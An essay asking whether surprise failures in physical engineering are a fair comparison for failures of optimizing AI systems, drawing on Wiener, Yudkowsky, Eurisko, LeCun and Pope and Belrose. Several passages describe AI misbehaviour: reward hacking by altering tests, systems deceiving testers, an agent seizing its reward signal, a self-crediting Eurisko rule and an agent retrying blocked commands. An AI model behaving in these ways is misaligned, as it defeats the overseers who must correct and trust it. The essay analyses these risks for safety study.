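# Are surprise failures in physical engineering a fair comparison for failures of AI systems that optimize?

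## The comparison and what would make it fair

Engineers who build aircraft, bridges and power stations put much of their effort into predicting how those things will fail. Companies that build large AI systems cannot yet predict failures in this way. Training shapes a system's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers toward a higher score, and developers only partly understand why the resulting system behaves as it does. Some people cite mature engineering as the standard that AI falls short of. Others answer that engineering has also had failures nobody predicted, and that people still chose to fly. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how similar the two kinds of ignorance are and on what people want to conclude from the similarity.

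### How the argument runs

The comparison usually starts from a contrast between what engineers know about their products and what anyone knows about advanced AI. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the physicist Steven Byrnes draws on several years at an engineering firm whose staff built missile guidance systems and an instrument for studying the sun's corona. Before his colleagues trusted a product, they knew exactly what it was for and what heat, vibration and load it would meet. They also had models that predicted the performance of the whole from the tolerances of single components and accounted for the odds and consequences of component failures. Byrnes thinks nobody has anything comparable for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of a capable human. His example is an AI told to found and run a company as Jeff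 Bezos did. Nobody could write its specification, because its value would lie in doing things that nobody has thought of yet.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Safety engineers make a similar complaint. They write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that this work always begins with the scope of the system and a list of its hazards. Classical cases, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), assume a precise design and hazards that engineers can find systematically. Two methods for finding them are fault tree analysis, which works backward from an accident to the combinations of faults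 that could produce it, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from each part's possible failures. Both methods need a design whose parts have known functions.

Not everyone thinks the gap is a reason to set the older methods aside. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whom Byrnes was answering, complained in 2021 that people worried about catastrophic AI risk wrongly rejected the safety practices of other fields. He wanted hundreds of pages of specified behaviours and error tolerances.

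The usual objection to the contrast is that it overstates how well engineers can foresee failures. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, a study of the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, John Downer (2010) argued that not every failure results from an error someone could in principle have foreseen, and he called the exceptions "epistemic accidents." His later book, *Rational Accidents*, argues that even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors, because no amount of care removes the limits of tests and models. This implies that the reliability the public demands of its most dangerous machines should be unattainable, yet Downer considers civil aviation a remarkable success. A closely related but separate claim is that not knowing how a system fails is normal, and that AI developers are therefore not unusual.

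The reply is that the surprises in aviation did not adapt. A fatigue crack in a metal panel grows by the same law whether or not inspectors are looking for it, but an AI system that pursues a goal might take another route when its developers close one. Byrnes writes that a capable system given a list of prohibitions, however long, "will find and exploit loopholes" in the course of getting things done.

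A last reply is that physical protections can also stop working, which makes the difference from AI smaller. Engineers establish that a protection works within the range of materials, sizes, loads and conditions they have experience with. When they move to a new material or a much smaller scale, it may fail even though nothing has reacted to it. *Rational Accidents* has a chapter on design stability that covers composites and Concorde, both departures from the designs that most aviation experience is based on. If old fixes stop working whenever designs change, the fact that physics does not adapt is less reassuring than it seems.

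### Hazards, surprises and countermeasures

Safety engineers distinguish a loss, which is a bad outcome, from a hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which urges AI developers to learn from earlier disasters, defines a hazard as a condition of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so.

A fixed hazard is a source of failure whose behaviour does not depend on the defences set against it. Ice on a wing is an example, because water freezes the same way whichever de-icing fluid the airline buys. A hazard can be fixed without being random. *Unsafe at any AUC* criticises older accident models for assuming that failures strike at random, when in fact risk follows the structure of the system. For example, a crack tends to start at the rivet hole under the highest stress, so its location is neither random nor strategic.

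A physical surprise is a failure caused by a mechanism that the designers did not know about or did not expect. The mechanism follows fixed physical laws, so the hazard is fixed even when it surprises them. One example is the battery fire aboard a Boeing 787 at Boston. *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan* (Squair, 2014), a message to other safety engineers, brings up Downer's term in discussing the fire.

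A countermeasure is any change made to prevent a known failure. Examples include a fireproof wall between an engine and a cabin, a penalty in an AI system's training, and a rule that forbids the system from deleting files.

A misaligned AI system pursues something its developers did not intend. It need not be malicious, though the word suggests malice to many readers. For example, a program that earns its reward by altering the tests it was supposed to pass would be misaligned. This is a case of reward hacking, which *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) lists among the failures that traditional safety engineering cannot handle alone.

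### Training search, run-time search and opponents

Much of the dispute depends on the claim that AI systems "look for" gaps in their defences. The phrase covers three processes that have little in common except that they all involve search. Search here means trying or comparing options and keeping those that score well, with or without intention.

Training search happens while developers are making the system. They choose a measure of success, and a training program changes the network's parameters, which are its internal numbers, a little at a time in whatever direction raises the score. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that people set the conditions but nobody designs the internal mechanisms that result. If training finds an unintended way to score well, further training strengthens it. If the developers notice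 and add a penalty, the next round of training moves the parameters toward whatever scores best under the amended rule. The result may be the behaviour they wanted or a variant that the penalty misses, and neither outcome requires anything in the process to represent the developers or their purposes.

Run-time search happens later, while a finished system is working on a task. A coding agent, a model that issues commands and reads the results, may have one command refused and try another that reaches the same file. This can happen without any change to its parameters. Byrnes's sentence about loopholes describes this kind of search, which requires only a system that pursues a goal and has several ways to reach it.

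An opponent is a searcher that takes into account the people defending against it and acts to defeat them. A burglar who learns the guard's rounds is an opponent. An AI system would be one too if it behaved well in tests because it had worked out that testers were watching. Amodei raises this possibility when he compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be of some use, but nobody should rely on it.

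Physical engineers also plan for opponents. Byrnes's list of the conditions that a product must withstand includes "adversaries trying to mess it up" alongside temperature and vibration. These adversaries are people outside the product, and the usual division between safety and security reflects that. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats safety as the question of whether a system avoids harm in non-adversarial environments, and security as a separate subject. This division works well enough until the system itself is the suspected opponent, because the problem can then remain even when there are no outside adversaries.

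Confusing these processes leads to two errors. One is to conclude that a system is scheming against its makers because training produced an unintended trick. The other is to conclude that a fix will hold because there is no sign of scheming, when training search can get around a penalty without any scheming. The processes may also be connected. Amodei thinks the nature of training makes it possible for a system to develop an ability to deceive and an inclination to seek power without anyone having put them there. If he is right, training search could produce an opponent, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

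### How to judge an analogy

In an argument from analogy, we take two things that are alike in some known respects, observe a further feature in one (the source), and conclude that the other (the target) has it too. Relying on resemblance alone has often led people to false conclusions. John Norton's *Analogy* (2011) gives the examples of the moon's depressions, which look like seas but hold no water, and whales, which resemble fish in many ways but have no gills. Counting resemblances does not make the inference reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relations "has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to lines, have the same logical properties, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of the same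 colour do.

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse gave a more detailed account, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of properties that two things share, the negative analogy is the set they don't share, and the neutral analogy is the set not yet known to be shared or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with the old picture of a gas as a swarm of billiard balls. Mass belongs to the positive analogy because balls and molecules both have it, and colour belongs to the negative analogy because only balls have it. Cross section belonged to the neutral analogy, because whether balls and molecules present the same one when they scatter was a question for research.

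Hesse set such properties out in columns. A small table for an aircraft and an AI system might start like this:

| | Aircraft structure | Large AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Entered service before its makers knew every way it could fail | The same |
| Negative analogy | Engineers specified the parts and what each one does | Training produced the internal mechanisms |
| Neutral analogy | Sources of failure behave the same way whatever the defences | In dispute |

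The strength of the analogy depends on how the properties in the rows bear on the conclusion. Hesse's own example was an argument from human beings on the earth to human beings on the moon. The argument is strong if the properties that the earth and moon share help to cause the presence of people on earth. But if the properties peculiar to the moon tend to prevent people from being there, the argument is weak or invalid, however long the list of similarities.

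She also required that none of the source's essential properties had been shown to be missing from the target. The encyclopedia's entry on analogical reasoning objects that this condition is too strict, because which properties are essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. For example, physicists of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries observed that heat passes from hotter regions to colder ones, much as a fluid would. They concluded that heat, like a fluid, is a substance whose quantity never changes, but by the middle of the nineteenth century Joule and others had shown that it converts into work. The likeness to a fluid was useful for describing how heat flows but not for inferring that heat is conserved.

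Paul Bartha's more recent test incorporates that lesson. It requires anyone arguing from an analogy to first state how, within the source, the shared properties are connected to the property being carried over to the target. The analogy then fails only if the target lacks something that connection depends on. Norton is more sceptical, and argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no general scheme sorts good analogies from bad, and that each inference needs some particular fact to warrant it. In a practical dispute, the two positions lead to roughly the same standard. A comparison is fair for a given inference when the two things share the property that inference rests on, so the same comparison can be fair for one inference and unfair for another.

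Whether the comparison is fair also depends on how strong a conclusion someone draws from it. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued from the earth to life on other planets. The logician Susan Stebbing later found his argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. The record of engineering easily supports the modest conclusion that other technologies have surprised their makers. Much more support is needed to conclude that AI will therefore be safe to use, and Mill's objection has force here because even developers find these systems opaque.

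### Three inferences from engineering to AI

People who invoke the engineering record usually want it to support one or more of these claims about AI:

1. A system can be run safely before its failures are understood.
2. Testing brings unknown failures to light.
3. A failure once fixed stays fixed.

Running a system before anyone understands its failures is tolerable when those failures are small or rare enough for people to survive them and learn. Safety margins and spare components also help if they protect against causes nobody has identified. Byrnes doubts this would be true of the most capable AI systems. His former colleagues could test their solar instrument for heat and radiation, but it had to work on its first visit to the corona. It did, after extensive modelling. He expects that developers will also get only one attempt with the first AI systems that have a chance to entrench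 their own power. A reader of his essay replied that developers would have a whole datacentre of such systems, so a few bad ones might be manageable, much as engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts, but this holds only if the copies don't all fail together.

The claim about testing depends on a system behaving under test as it will in use, or differing in ways that the testers can calculate. Byrnes describes good engineering tests as producing many measurements, not just a pass or fail. Engineers compare these measurements with their models, and a mismatch can reveal a failure they didn't know about. Without a model, they have much less to compare the measurements with. Distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and those of use, weakens the inference from test to use even for simple machines. For example, a car that is 99.99 per cent reliable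 on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at speed in cold rain. An opponent would weaken the inference in another way, because the system would then respond to the test itself.

A fix lasts if the cause of the failure keeps acting as it did when engineers studied it, and if the design stays within the conditions under which they showed the fix works. When the hazard doesn't change, the first condition holds by definition, so engineers mainly need to check the second. With an AI system, either condition might not hold, and this may depend on whether the search happens during training or at run time. A penalty might keep working in a finished model that searches only at run time but fail as soon as training resumes, or the reverse.

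Any one of the three claims can be true when another is false. Byrnes imagines physicists who fear that a nuclear weapon of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere, and who test a bomb of a tenth that yield, then a fifth, and so on upward. The hazard is fixed and there is no opponent, yet the small tests give no warning and the first failure leaves no chance to try again. We can also imagine an AI system that finds a way round every fix, but only in small, visible, reversible ways. Its developers could run it for years even though none of their repairs lasted.

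## The view that the comparison fails because physics does not look for gaps

People who reject the engineering comparison usually accept that physical failures have surprised engineers. They object that these failures do not adapt to countermeasures, while a system that searches may. This argument predates modern AI, and its best early statements come from the mathematician Norbert Wiener and from computer security.

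### Wiener's two devils

Wiener, who named the field of cybernetics, described the scientist as playing a game against disorder. In the revised text of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he asked what kind of devil the scientist was playing against. He took his two candidates from an old religious dispute about whether evil is a power of its own or only a lack of good.

The Manichaean devil is an opponent who will use any trick to win. He keeps his policy secret and changes it if he sees us starting to work it out. The Augustinian devil is only "the measure of our own weakness". Uncovering him may take all our resources, but afterwards he does not change his policy just to confuse us again. Wiener thought nature was an Augustinian devil, and quoted Einstein's remark that the Lord is subtle but not simply mean.

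Wiener argued that a research physicist's success depends on his best moments, because he can take as long as he likes over his experiments without worrying that nature will catch on to his methods. A chess player's worst moments matter more, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. Wiener said that carelessness at critical moments kept spoiling his own chess, though he had done effective work in science. He also thought scientists were easy to fool in war and politics because they were used to an honourable enemy.

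In Wiener's terms, an engineer who finds out why a panel cracks has beaten an Augustinian devil and can keep using the knowledge, at least for similar panels. Knowledge of a Manichaean opponent's methods may lose its value the first time someone acts on it. But Wiener's physicist works in a laboratory and can take as long as he likes, while an airline has passengers in the air. A flaw can kill them before anyone finds it, even when no opponent is exploiting it.

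### Satan's computer

Computer security deals with Wiener's first devil every day. *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, discusses cryptographic protocols, which are short exchanges of coded messages that let two parties, such as a bank and a cash machine, confirm who they are dealing with. People keep finding errors in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol has only about two to five messages. Anderson and Needham blamed the presence of an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compared a network under the opponent's control to a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment", which they called Satan's computer. Most programmers only have to deal with Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong without anyone choosing when.

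Two of their examples show how long an error can stay hidden. In 1982 Denning and Sacco published a three-message protocol for giving two people a shared secret key. Alice signs a message containing the key and the time, then encrypts it so that only Bob can open it. The signed part does not include the recipient's name, so Bob can encrypt it again for Charlie and pretend to be Alice until the timestamp expires. Abadi noticed this in 1994.

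Needham had proposed the other protocol with Schroeder in 1978, and it took seventeen years for Lowe to find an attack on it. The attack resembles a trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, in which you play two grandmasters at once, one as white and the other as black, and pass each one's moves to the other. In the protocol, Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest Charlie, who forwards her opening to Bob as if she had sent it to him. Charlie can't read Bob's coded challenge, but he can pass it to Alice, who decodes it and sends him the answer. He sends that answer to Bob, who then believes he is talking to Alice. Naming the parties inside the messages would have prevented both attacks.

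These flaws had been present since publication, and nothing suggests that the repairs would wear off, so the two cases are evidence about testing, not evidence that fixes fail. Messages would almost never arrive by accident in the order that Lowe's attack requires, so a protocol could run for years without showing the flaw. But an attacker who has worked out a rare combination of messages can send it every day, whereas a rare combination of loads on a bridge is still rare after somebody has calculated it.

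The paper also describes an incomplete patch. Woo and Lam designed a protocol in which a trusted server helps a user prove her presence to a machine. An attacker could swap the server's answers about two people who were logging on at the same time. Needham proposed adding the user's name to the server's reply, which stopped the swap. But the server still had no way to tell which machine the user wanted to reach, so an attacker could persuade her to log on to him and use her response to log on somewhere else in her name. Preventing this required the messages to name the machine as well.

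### The security mindset

Such cases teach a habit of thought that the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset. While good engineers think about how to make something work, people with this mindset think about how someone could make it fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for many years that AI developers need a similar habit. He says a bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs one against which *every* attack within the opponent's reach fails, and surviving all the attacks so far is only probabilistic evidence of that. This contrast is a little too simple, because a bridge also has to stand under every load in some range. But bridge engineers can often work out which load is worst and check that one, whereas nobody has a list of attacks from which to pick the worst.

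Yudkowsky does not assume that an AI system will be an enemy, and it won't be if the developers succeed. He thinks similar scrutiny is still necessary because the option that scores highest may be one the designers never considered, and designers tend to stop looking once they have thought of a pleasant one. For example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for improving the compression of its sensory data would do science and make art. Both do reveal patterns that help with compression, but the system could score far higher by building a device that sends it an encrypted stream of zeros and then reveals the key, because data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

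### The nearest unblocked strategy

It may not help much to forbid such an option once someone has noticed it. Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter whose designers protected the credit on a customer's token but left the tariff code unprotected. Customers could not forge more credit, but someone could achieve the same thing by making a token with a price of a fraction of a cent per unit, which would keep the meter running almost for ever.

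Yudkowsky calls an option of this kind the nearest unblocked strategy, and he expects AI developers to encounter it repeatedly. His example is an AI whose developers want it to produce human happiness. The process goes like this:

1. Of the options the system can find, giving people heroin scores highest.
2. The developers add a penalty for giving people heroin. The best remaining option looks acceptable.
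3. The system's options widen, perhaps because it has become more capable. They now include another drug that does much the same as heroin but falls outside the wording of the penalty, and this becomes the best option.
4. The developers add a penalty for that drug, and the same thing happens the next time the options widen.

The system first chooses the option *x* with the highest score *U*(*x*). The penalty changes the score to *U*(*x*) − *P*(*x*), where *P* is large for the behaviour the developers described and zero for everything else. An option just outside the description therefore keeps its original score, which is likely to be high because the option shares most of the features that gave the forbidden one a high score. During step 2 the developers see the bad behaviour stop and may conclude that they have fixed it, but they have only tested the penalty against the options the system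 had at the time.

One of Yudkowsky's three preconditions for this is a search that, when blocked at one option, may find a similar one that meets the same criterion. The system might search by choosing actions for their consequences, but other kinds of search would also meet the precondition.

The domain also has to be too rich for anyone to be sure they have described every relevant option similar to the forbidden one. For example, nobody can check every chemical that might act like heroin. Tic-tac-toe is too simple to meet this condition. If we forbid a program to play in the centre, we can check the other eight squares and confirm that none has nearly the same strategic value.

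Finally, the developers must lack a complete specification of what they want. Chess is too rich for people to list all the winning moves, but developers can give a chess program an exact definition of a won game, so they don't need an endless series of patches to say what good play is. For comparison, Yudkowsky imagines an early, incompetent program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its developers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

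A crack in a wing does not meet the first precondition, because it does not try alternatives. Reinforcing the weakest bolt in a frame makes another bolt the weakest, which looks a bit like a neighbouring strategy, but engineers can calculate which bolt that will be from the same laws they used for the first, and there are usually few enough bolts to check them all. Yudkowsky's remedy for AI is meant to make checking similarly manageable. He would have a system act only within kinds of behaviour that people have approved, instead of letting it choose anything they have not banned from a growing space of options.

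### Eurisko's two tournaments

The best-known historical example is Eurisko, a program written by Douglas Lenat at Stanford. In July 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that the program altered its fleets, ran simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Each ship involved about fifty choices and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so there were far too many combinations to test them all.

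Most of the other players brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about fifteen ships and sank about five. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and its opponent had one. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was too agile for normal weapons to hit. If a battle was going badly, Lenat could keep only this ship at the front until the others had been repaired.

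The organisers then changed the rules. Lenat says they prohibited repairs to damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. He describes other changes in a companion paper. The 1982 rules banned Eurisko's fighters, which had carried just enough extra equipment to reach the battle without a carrier and then jettisoned it. His side had also used warships as the fleet's fuel tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the back, and the organisers made this exchange slower.

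According to Lenat, the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". In one new loophole, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank, which kept it from reducing the fleet's agility. The 1982 fleet, made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour, won again.

Most of the evidence for this story comes from Lenat. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) repeats it largely from his papers and from interviews with him. It adds Lenat's recollection that the organisers announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the event, and that afterwards they threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time. Lenat's papers differ slightly on whether the unhittable ship was useless or illegal in 1982. Some 35 years later, a player named Pete treated both wins as fact on a Traveller forum and pointed to a published listing of the 1981 fleet,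 but he asked whether a listing of the 1982 fleet existed and whether the tournaments had used special rules.

There is more doubt about who deserves the credit. Every twelve hours or so of running time, Lenat went through the results, removed design rules he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. One contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks even that was probably generous to Eurisko, since Lenat was promoting his software.

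If the sceptic is right, the tournaments are weak evidence about what machines do. They are still decent evidence about rules, because the organisers were trying to patch a long rulebook against a search for winning fleets, whether mostly by a program or a person. The tournaments don't fit Yudkowsky's description exactly, though. Having a ship sink itself was similar to the blocked exchange, because both got damaged ships out of the way, but the 1982 fleet as a whole was nearly the opposite of the 1981 one. The patches also created some of the loopholes, which goes beyond failing to block a similar strategy.

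### Search without malice

Lenat wanted to win, but nothing in his account suggests that Eurisko had any idea of the organisers or their intentions. It kept designs that did well under whatever rules it was given. Johnson describes a more striking case from inside the program. Eurisko scored each of its rules of thumb by worth, and Lenat noticed one whose score kept rising, though it turned out to do nothing useful. The rule looked for the most valuable new ideas in the program and entered its own name as their creator. Eurisko had produced it by varying and combining older rules, and kept it because it scored well.

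Wiener had read about something similar in the work of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A machine with a fairly random structure passes quickly through its unstable states and stays longer in its stable ones, so it comes to look purposeful even though nobody built a purpose into it. Wiener compared this to natural selection. His two devils therefore leave out an important possibility, a process that adapts but has no policy to keep secret.

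Yudkowsky's argument requires only a process of that kind, with or without malice. But concealment affects how bad the result would be. Yudkowsky concedes that the cycle of patches might not be fatal if the system kept checking new plans with its users, let them change its goals and hid nothing from them, though he wouldn't want to rely on this. If the system were working against its developers, they might never see the behaviour they needed to patch next.

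In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the same institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its tenth chapter, "A Cursed Problem", covers what makes an engineering problem hard, which hard problems people have faced before, and how people should act when they learn they face one. The book's official site describes the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe", and attributes the difficulty to basic features of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look to the hardest problems in the history of engineering for warnings about AI, and object only to taking reassurance from that history.

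### Learning the rule behind the patches

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a way out of the cycle in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. Once the owner has also forbidden it to break blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases, it might be better to have the robot treat these rules as examples and work out what they have in common. The robot has to generalise to some extent anyway, because even the rule about white vases must apply in every room and every kind of light.

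Armstrong hoped that the method could go much further, so that a system told not to vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings or obey orders from a drunk person might infer that it should not imprison small children. If so, developers would no longer need to list every act similar to a forbidden one, and Yudkowsky's second precondition would matter much less. Armstrong left open whether developers could supply enough examples, and whether the system might learn to manipulate the people giving them.

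One commenter was optimistic because neural networks often generalise well to unseen examples, apparently since training tends to find relatively simple patterns before complicated ones. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours of vase not to break, so training would favour it. Another commenter thought the example was unfair. If a grandfather scolds a child for breaking a white vase, the child doesn't conclude that breaking other vases is allowed, and a human-level AI should understand at least as much.

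The main answer in the discussion is that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. Suppose people reward a system by pressing a button. The rule that reward comes from button presses fits all the data and is simpler than any account of what the people value, so a preference for simple rules would make matters worse. The same problem came up with AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would control the signal and use it to train the agent, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the signal.

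Yudkowsky's third precondition supports a broader version of this answer. If a system had a complete idea of what people consider bad, a single instruction to avoid it would be enough. But he thinks human values are so complicated that a set of human-written examples is unlikely to cover all of them, and the gaps will become apparent when the system has more options. Armstrong appears to have written a later comment saying that he no longer really agrees with his old post, without specifying which parts he would give up.

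His proposal still seems right about vases, where the owner's rule is also the simple one. In the button case, more examples of the same kind would not help, because every reward the system has received came from a press of the button. The developers would need examples in which pressing the button differs from doing what people want, and they would have to recognise those cases before the system does.

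## The view that AI failures are ordinary engineering failures

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI will become safe much as jet aircraft did. Others defend the engineering comparison for different reasons, and some of their arguments would hold even if AI systems look for gaps.

### How turbojets became safe

In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered Yudkowsky's fear that a slightly flawed superintelligence would take over as soon as someone switched it on. He compared this to imagining that people in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand passengers on it without testing it and hope it didn't blow up. Airliners became very safe through decades of fine tuning. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.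 He thinks nobody has begun to solve the corresponding problem for superintelligent AI, because nobody has a good design for such a system yet.

TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. Jets are good evidence that fixes can last and accumulate. They also show that people can run a machine before they understand all its failures, but only because, after each crash, everyone else could still investigate it and change the next aircraft. Yudkowsky claims that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would not leave us able to do this, and the history of jets is not evidence for or against that claim.

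Besides refinement, LeCun proposes hard-wiring objectives into a system so that, by construction, it cannot produce an output that violates its guardrails. The system would look for the output that best accomplishes the task among those that satisfy every guardrail, so its developers would not have to rely on training to make it behave well. He compares writing the guardrails to writing laws for people, and thinks others have exaggerated the difficulty. But people look for gaps in laws, as tax advisers do professionally, and guardrails may likewise leave the nearest unblocked strategy open.

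LeCun would reply that AI has no reason to scheme. He thinks the desire to dominate comes from being a social species with a hierarchy, and he cites orangutans as clever animals that lack that desire. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that intelligence brings ambition, but it doesn't address badly worded guardrails. A system searching for the best permitted output can find a gap in the wording without having any ambition.

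### Whether language models search

The opposing view's main premise is that AI systems search, and LeCun has come close to denying this for language models. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in *Dædalus*, he discusses what he sees as the limits of large language models (LLMs) and says, "There's no search in a pure LLM" (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Such a model repeatedly estimates which piece of text is likely to come next and adds one, without comparing several complete answers to choose the best.

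LeCun meant this as a criticism of what the models can do, not as a reason to think them safe. He says that searching for an answer to a new problem is "absolutely crucial" to intelligence. He wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. Given a target state, the machine would then search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. It would search among abstract representations instead of words.

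Such a machine would search at run time by design. LeCun's guardrails fit it much better than they fit a pure language model, because they work by constraining a search over outputs. Anyone reassured by the absence of search in language models would therefore lose that reassurance if the machines LeCun wants were built.

This reassurance is limited even for present systems. LeCun says that some of them, which he no longer counts as pure language models, generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. He calls this a primitive kind of search. He also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that outputs like the good ones score higher. A machine can check the outputs when they are computer programs or mathematical proofs. This kind of training is a form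 of search, whether or not the finished model searches at run time.

Companies also run language models as agents. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that early models could answer single prompts but could not carry out complex tasks, so companies added training in coding, hacking and playing games. The essay also claims that this training gives models goals based on task success, which is more disputable. But an agent can try alternatives whether or not it has such a goal. If it runs a command, reads the error message and runs a different command, it is searching, even if it writes each command one word at a time and never compares options internally.

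LeCun's remarks about how language models fail fit the engineering comparison better. Developers can train a model on the most common questions, but there are always many rarer ones, and a model that seemed very clever may talk nonsense when someone words a question in an unfamiliar way. This is an ordinary failure under conditions that earlier experience didn't cover. It can happen without an optimizer or an opponent searching for weaknesses, but it still makes a good test result less informative.

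### Whether training makes an opponent

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose defend current training methods more directly. In their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reports the estimate in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Pope thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to apply the habits of computer security to training. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that gives a system good values 99% of the time doesn't get worse with use, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, isn't an adversary adapting to defeat it. Released chatbots do face adversaries, but these are users trying to trick them, not the chatbots themselves.

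He accepts that a bad enough failure of training would produce a hostile system, but he denies that this possibility makes training a contest with an enemy, because the hostile system doesn't exist yet and can't interfere with the work of preventing it. In his view, an opponent exists only if training creates one, and developers should concentrate on not creating one. He thinks it is probably impossible to build a defence that would withstand every hostile intelligence.

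Pope also doubts that training produces the drives people fear. Water flows downhill as though to minimise its gravitational energy, but a lake does not dig its bed deeper. Similarly, he argues, a model that has learned to predict text does not act to make text more predictable. He thinks reward strengthens whatever kind of thinking led to it. People came to like ice cream only because eating it activated their reward circuits. He therefore advises developers not to reward AI systems for bad actions.

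Developers have advantages that parents and employers lack. They can read and change every parameter in a network, and Pope and Belrose expect gradient descent to remove any machinery for secret plotting that doesn't improve the score. Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain's own learning doesn't necessarily erase it. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also points out that having a network's parameters is very different from understanding them, and research into what they mean has been slow.

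Pope is right that gradient descent is not a burglar, and his argument is a good corrective to treating each unintended trick as a sign of scheming. But it doesn't show that a penalty in training will work. Gradient descent strengthens whatever scores well, so the advice not to reward bad actions works only if the measure scores those actions poorly. In reward hacking, it has already scored the wrong thing well. Pope concedes that the advice isn't easy to follow, because developers often use a learned reward function whose exact shape they don't know.

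The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a similar explanation for the recent security breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he blames companies for relentlessly training models on imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He thinks this leads to cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better, and he recommends narrow applications with carefully calibrated measures. His diagnosis and remedy are ordinary engineering, but the failure he describes comes from optimising against a score, and a cracked panel involves no comparable process.

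### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the defences outside the model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat accidents as the responsibility of the companies that develop and deploy AI, with regulation where market incentives are too weak. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. They think the differences in safety partly explain the companies' differing success.

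Proponents of this view take some of their recommended controls from system safety, the engineering field that studies accidents in complex systems. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when some measurement passes a limit. From computer security they take the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. They also want designers to make an AI system's actions reversible where possible. Many of these controls work even when nobody knows why the system misbehaved, just as a household circuit breaker trips whether the fault is in the kettle or the wiring.

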